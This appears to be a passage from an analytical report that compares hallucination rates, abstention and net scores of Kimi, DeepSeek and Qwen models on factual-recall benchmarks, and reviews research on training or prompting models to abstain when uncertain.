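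The same prompt can still suit some models better than others. V4-Pro answered at least 96% of the v1 questions even though the prompt invited it to decline, so removing that invitation could raise its accuracy by at most about 3 points. K2.6 declined or partly answered 41%, so it could gain far more. Jackson and colleagues published results for only one prompt, so their results don't show how much a firmer instruction would reduce V4-Pro's guessing.

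### Graders

Artificial Analysis has used at least three graders for AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview later replaced it. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose grades it had found to agree strongly with human judgment.

That update also changed the graders for two other tests and revised a fourth. Most models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Scores on AA-Omniscience itself could have changed more. If a test makes up 15% of an index, its score can change by more than 6 points while the index changes by one (calculated).

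Artificial Analysis applied the new graders to all its published results, so current scores are comparable in this respect, but launch reports from before August aren't fully comparable with later ones. For instance, V4.1-Flash's five-point lead over V4-Pro comes from comparing a September score with one from April, so the change of grader could account for part of it.

The original grading instructions were also inconsistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but an example marks "28.1 million" as partially correct when the reference answer is 28. Errors that affect all models equally do little harm to a ranking, but this inconsistency could favor models that round their answers. If the grader marks 1% of a model's replies as incorrect when they are correct, the model loses one point of accuracy and two points of net score (calculated).

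Random variation between runs is much smaller. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is half a point if they used a scale from −1 to 1. Neither this variation nor a few grading errors could explain the gap between V4-Pro's hallucination rate and K2.6's.

### Search tools and hosts

A search tool can make a closed-book score meaningless. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, phil111 complained that the SimpleQA scores published for a GLM model came from tests with access to an external database. phil111 estimated that almost every model scores between 80 and 90 with such access. V4-Flash, which scored 34% on SimpleQA Verified in Think Max, would gain around 50 points. The estimate is informal, but Instruct-2507's score of 54.3% is far below that range, so an active search tool probably doesn't explain it.

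Search agents also found copies of the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions on SimpleQA and two other tests. This doesn't affect scores on AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on that test.

Open-weight models raise a further problem because different companies can host the same weights differently. Alibaba offers Instruct-2507 in two numerical formats, one of 438 gigabytes and the other of 220. The smaller one stores each parameter less precisely, which could in principle make weakly stored facts harder to recall. Hosts can also choose different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 and warns that a setting meant to prevent repetition can slightly reduce performance. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning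 models, unless the developer recommends otherwise.

The effect of hosting on factual recall is uncertain. Hosting probably can't explain why V4-Pro guesses so much more than K2.6, since small losses of precision are unlikely to stop a model from declining to answer.

### Developers' scores and independent tests

Developers' own scores aren't always inflated. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested leading models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the developers' scores. But GPQA is multiple-choice, and a model that declines to answer is less of a problem there than on SimpleQA.

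On the fact tests, developers mostly report similar scores for GPT-4o. It scored 59.3% on Chinese SimpleQA in He and colleagues' tests, 58.7% in DeepSeek's and 60.2% in Qwen's, although they didn't all test the same version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied more, from 46.2% in He and colleagues' tests to 55.4% in DeepSeek's. The versions may have differed here too. Claude also declined 27% of the questions in He and colleagues' tests, so a small change in the prompt could have changed its score a lot.

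The agreement on GPT-4o suggests that Qwen's testing method was sound, but it can't show whether Instruct-2507 had already seen the questions. In the same model card, Qwen reported 41.8% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reportedly measured only 11%. Different question sets or settings could explain some of that gap. Until someone outside Alibaba tests Instruct-2507 on new questions of the same kind, its 54.3% is poor evidence that Qwen had caught up in factual knowledge.

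## Whether a model can abstain more without losing correct answers

A model that guesses too often may still be able to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it can, its developer can train it to withhold the wrong ones, and its accuracy should hardly fall. If it can't, any attempt to reduce wrong answers will also remove correct ones in about the same proportion. The change in accuracy when a model abstains more is therefore a test of whether it can tell the two apart, even without asking it for its confidence.

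Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) attributes that model's lower hallucination rate to a "slightly greater tendency" to abstain, while the later report on K2.6 mentions a "greater capability" when describing that model's lower rate. A lower rate could result from either.

### What random abstention costs

Suppose a model answers a share A of all questions correctly and a share W wrongly, leaving partial answers aside. It then declines a further share d of the questions, picked at random from those it used to answer. On average it gives up

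$$\text{right answers lost} = d \times \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, declining 20 of them at random would remove, on average, 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If it declines 20 and loses only two or three right answers, it is good at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

Successive versions of one model allow a rough version of this test. The table shows seven models from three families, all on AA-Omniscience v1.

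| Model | Reasoning setting and date | Weights | Accuracy | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Reasoning, January 2026 | Public | 33% | 44% | 24% | 65% | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning, April 2026 | Public | 33% | 26% | 41% | 39% | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | Max, July 2026 | Public since launch month | 46% | 28% | 26% | 51% | +18 |
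| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Max, April 2026 | Public | 37% | 60% | 3% | 96% | −23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Not stated, July 2026 | Not public at launch | 37% | 53% | 10% | 84% | −16 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Reasoning, 2026 | Closed | 30% | 16% | 54% | 23% | +14 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Not stated, 2026 | Public from August 2026 | 31% | 28% | 41% | 40% | +4 |

The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated, as are the accuracies of K2.5 and Qwen3.7 Max and the net score of Qwen3.8 Max.

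### Kimi K2.5 and K2.6

Kimi K2.5 had a hallucination rate of 64% at its launch in January, though Artificial Analysis later gave the rate as 65%. Its predecessor, K2 Thinking, had a rate of 74%.

K2.6 gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than K2.5, while accuracy stayed at about 33%. About 43% of K2.5's answers were right, so randomly declining 18 of every 100 questions, all from those it had answered, would have lowered its accuracy by 7 to 8 points. To remove 18 wrong answers this way, K2.5 would have had to decline two fifths of the questions it answered, which would have lowered accuracy by about 13 points (all figures calculated). Rounding in the published scores could hide a loss of only about one point.

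K2.6's extra abstentions therefore fell on questions it would have got wrong much more often than random abstentions would have, unless K2.6 also became better at answering, which it may well have done. The two models are the same size, but Moonshot changed more than the tendency to abstain. K2.6's Elo rating on GDPval-AA, a test of practical office tasks, rose from 1309 to 1520. K2.6 also used about 160 million reasoning tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, roughly twice as many as K2.5. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on fact questions, and could have done the same for K2.6. In that case, K2.6 might have abstained on several questions per 100 that it would have answered correctly, and made up for them by correctly answering questions that K2.5 had got wrong.

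Totals can't rule this out. Artificial Analysis tested both models on the same questions, so it could count the questions that K2.5 answered correctly and K2.6 declined. A count near zero would be strong evidence that K2.6 can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

MiniMax's M2.7 shows the same pattern more strongly. It gave about 41 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than M2.5, and its accuracy rose by one point, whereas abstaining at random would have lowered it by about 11 points (calculated). Z.ai's GLM-5, by contrast, seems to have lost a little accuracy.

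### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its July update

Accuracy was 37% for both the April version of V4-Flash and the July version, V4-Flash-0731. Between the two versions, the share of questions the model declined or partly answered rose from 3% to 10%, and wrong answers fell from 60% to 53% (calculated). Artificial Analysis gives the fall in the hallucination rate as 12 points in one passage and 11 in another.

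Random abstention on this scale would have lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points (calculated). That drop is much smaller than the one calculated for Kimi, and because both 37% figures are rounded, accuracy could have fallen by up to a point. Some of the extra 7% may also be partial answers rather than abstentions. V4-Flash-0731 probably did better than random abstention, but the evidence is weaker than the unchanged 37% suggests.

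Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation here than for K2.6, because the July model used 12% fewer tokens on the Intelligence Index than the April model. But the July model improved on every test in the index, gaining 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 17 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With changes that large, it may have gained some correct answers while withholding others.

The update replaced few wrong answers with abstentions, even if it replaced no correct ones. V4-Flash-0731 would have to replace about 28 more wrong answers per 100 questions with abstentions to match K2.6's hallucination rate (calculated). The first wrong answers a model withholds should be the easiest to recognize, such as those about a name that wasn't in its training data. The next ones are harder to distinguish from correct answers, so each further increase in abstention should lose more correct answers than the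 last.

### When hallucination rates rise again

Kimi K3 got 13 more questions per 100 right than K2.6 and declined about 15 fewer (calculated), while giving only one or two more wrong answers. Its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%, mostly because higher accuracy shrank the denominator, which is the number of questions not answered correctly. If K3's share of wrong answers had stayed at K2.6's 26%, the rate would still have risen to 48%, which accounts for 9 of the 12 points.

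A user who asks both models the same questions will therefore get about as many wrong answers from K3 as from K2.6, and many more correct ones. K3 is still somewhat more likely to guess. On the questions it didn't answer correctly, K2.6 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 39% of the time. At that rate, K3 would have answered about 21% of all the test questions wrongly, rather than 28% (calculated). K3 also has nearly three times as many parameters, so comparing the two models shows little about how many correct answers a model would lose by abstaining more if its knowledge stayed the same.

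DeepSeek's move from V3.2 to V4-Pro has the same ambiguity. Artificial Analysis reports a higher hallucination rate for V4-Pro but doesn't give V3.2's rate. Given V3.2's net score of −21, V4-Pro gave fewer wrong answers overall if V3.2's hallucination rate was above about 79% (calculated).

Alibaba's closed Max models had a wider range of scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking a net score of −34 in January 2026, and Qwen3.7 Max scored +14 later in the year. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Qwen3.7 Max had the lowest hallucination rate of the frontier models compared, 23%, partly because it declined more than half the questions. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the same 30% accuracy as Qwen3.7 Max, it answered 64% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 16% for Qwen3.7 Max (both calculated).

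Qwen3.8 Max then lost part of that gain. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that its hallucination rate rose to 40% while accuracy stayed around 31%. Both Qwen rates are second-hand reports of Artificial Analysis' results, but they imply a 10- or 11-point fall in net score (calculated), which is consistent with the 10 points The Decoder gives.

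This reversal is more informative than K3's because accuracy barely changed. Qwen3.8 Max answered about 12 more questions per 100 than Qwen3.7 Max, and almost all the additional answers were wrong (calculated). If Qwen3.7 Max had been abstaining on many questions it could have answered correctly, Qwen3.8 Max should have gotten some of them right. As in the Kimi comparison, random abstention would have lowered the more cautious model's accuracy by 6 to 7 points, but Qwen3.7 Max was at most about a point behind (calculated). Qwen3.7 Max therefore seems to have lost few correct answers by abstaining more, at least on the questions that Qwen3.8 Max answered. The 41% of questions that both versions may have declined could still include some they would have answered correctly.

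Alibaba published the weights for the August version of Qwen3.8 Max, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the September release as proprietary. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the licence for the published weights requires some services with revenue above $50 million a year to seek a separate agreement. Outsiders could use the August weights to make the model answer every question it declines, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this with Qwen3.7 Max's weights.

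### Training small models to abstain

Experiments can remove the main weakness of these comparisons by training every version from the same starting model on the same data. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the closed-book tests TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

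Researchers compared three ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, then trains it on examples that answer those questions with "I don't know". TruthRL uses reinforcement learning and by default rewards each reply the same way the net score counts it. UCPO is a related method whose reward for abstaining changes during training.

Alternatively, a separate program can decide when to abstain. The model answers every question, and the program estimates the model's confidence in each answer and replaces any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold with an abstention. The program can estimate confidence from semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning, or from a probe of the model's internal activity.

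Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. They then split the result into answering better and choosing better. In this report's terms, let c be the attempt rate and r the share of answers that are wrong. Let e be the share the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, f the net share of questions that training turns from wrong to right, and D the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. Then

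$$r = \frac{e - f - (1 - c)D}{c}.$$

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 40 questions, 34 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects 3 of its other mistakes. That leaves 60 − 34 − 3 = 23 wrong answers among the 60 questions it still answers, or 38%. If it had declined 40 questions at random, D would have equaled e, and it would have originally gotten only 24 of them wrong.

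Averaged across the nine combinations of model and test, D was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for thresholding the original model's semantic entropy. The original models already had a signal that separated right from wrong answers about as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL's advantage came from answering better, which removed about five wrong answers per 100 it gave.

The next table gives the average share of answers that were wrong, with every column measured at the attempt rate of the model in the first column. The last column uses models that Zhang and colleagues trained only to answer correctly, penalizing abstentions as heavily as mistakes.

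| Method of training to abstain | Trained to abstain | Original model with semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Two of the three methods did worse than filtering the original model's answers. TruthRL did better than the filter on average, but not everywhere. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B answered 20% of the questions after TruthRL training and got 31% of those answers wrong, compared with 28% for the filtered original. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of the questions with either method, and 16% of its answers were wrong after TruthRL, compared with 22% with the filter. TruthRL therefore raised the share of all questions answered correctly from about 57% to 61% (calculated).

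Selective abstention lost few correct answers. The original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. If the same share of K2.6's additional abstentions replaced correct answers, K2.6 lost about 3 correct answers per 100 questions (calculated) and must have gained about as many elsewhere to stay at 33%. The true loss was probably larger, because small models get most PopQA questions wrong, so even indiscriminate abstention on that test mostly removes wrong answers.

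### Rewards are a poor control

Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL models with an abstention reward of +0.5 or −0.5 instead of zero. To maximize its expected reward, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75% with the +0.5 reward and above 25% with the −0.5 reward (calculated), so its attempt rate should rise sharply as the reward falls. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the attempt rates were within 5 points of each other. At rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of TriviaQA, and Qwen3-8B answered 19.0%, 20.1% and 20.3% of PopQA. In the ninth combination, Llama on PopQA, the attempt rate fell from 45.5% to 38.2% as the reward fell, when it should have risen.

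This complicates the argument that accuracy scores taught DeepSeek and Qwen models to guess. Qwen3-8B still declined about 80% of PopQA questions when it lost half a point for each abstention, so a reward that modestly discourages abstaining may not be enough to produce a model like V4-Pro. Producing one would take a reward that treats abstentions and mistakes alike, or some other cause. The result also means that a developer can train a model that abstains more or less than intended, so Qwen3.8 Max's extra guesses may not have been deliberate.

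Training for accuracy alone raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination. Its effect on self-knowledge depended on the model. For the two Qwen models, most changes in AUROC were modest. For Llama, confidence signals based on the model's probabilities and repeated answers often became much less useful, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A probe refitted after training worked about as well as before.

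Even after accuracy training has taught a model to answer everything, the model may therefore still contain usable information about which answers are wrong. But these experiments tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest testing larger models and other tasks next.

### Prompting a model to abstain

A prompt can change how often a model abstains without changing its parameters. Zong and colleagues, whose confidence tests showed that GPT-5 mini could recognize many of its mistakes, designed a prompt called I-CALM to do this. They ask the model to give its confidence with each answer and tell it that it will score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

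Zong and colleagues required a best guess after each abstention, which makes it possible to count the right answers the model withheld. That count is missing for Kimi and DeepSeek. The results below are from PopQA.

| Model | Prompt | Attempt rate | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
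| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70.4% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

If a model abstained at random, the last two columns would add up to 100%. They add up to almost exactly that for Llama under the plain instruction, which led it to decline nearly everything. With I-CALM they add up to 149%, so Llama could abstain selectively with the same parameters and a different prompt. A model that abstains poorly under one instruction may just be responding badly to that instruction.

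GPT-5 mini withheld more than half its correct answers under the plain instruction, which resembles the one in the AA-Omniscience prompt. Models that decline often on AA-Omniscience, such as K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max, could be withholding correct answers too. The Qwen3.8 Max result suggests that Qwen3.7 Max withheld few, but there is no comparable check for K2.6.

Changing the announced payoffs had uneven effects. In one test on GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, and the share of wrong answers withheld stayed at about 47% or 48%. When they instead raised the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, that share rose to 78%, but the share of right answers kept fell from 90% to 68%. GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating expected payoffs, since a 100-point penalty should have made it decline almost every question.

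The gains carried over to other models and questions. Zong and colleagues tested five models, including the open-weight Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. In 14 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, abstentions were better targeted at wrong answers with the full I-CALM prompt than with two simpler versions that included payoffs and confidence but no principles. The benefit was strongest on PopQA and larger for rare facts than for common ones, but it remained on SimpleQA Verified, where the models could recall few of the answers. Accuracy changed only modestly when the models had to answer every question, so the prompt mainly changed which questions they answered rather than what they could recall.

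### What is at stake for V4-Pro

Neither Zong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a DeepSeek or Kimi model. But a tester could apply the same approach to V4-Pro by withholding its least confident answers until its attempt rate fell to K2.6's 59%.

| V4-Pro, AA-Omniscience v1 | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested at Max, April 2026 | 43% | 53% | −10 |
| Attempt rate of 59%, declining at random | 26% | 33% | −6 |
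| Attempt rate of 59%, 84% of new abstentions on wrong answers | 37% | 22% | +16 |

The last two rows are calculated, and the last is optimistic because it uses TruthRL's average from easier conditions. If V4-Pro abstained at random, its net score would barely improve and it would lose 17 correct answers per 100 questions. If it targeted its abstentions as accurately as TruthRL does, it would lose about 6 and be 10 points ahead of K2.6.
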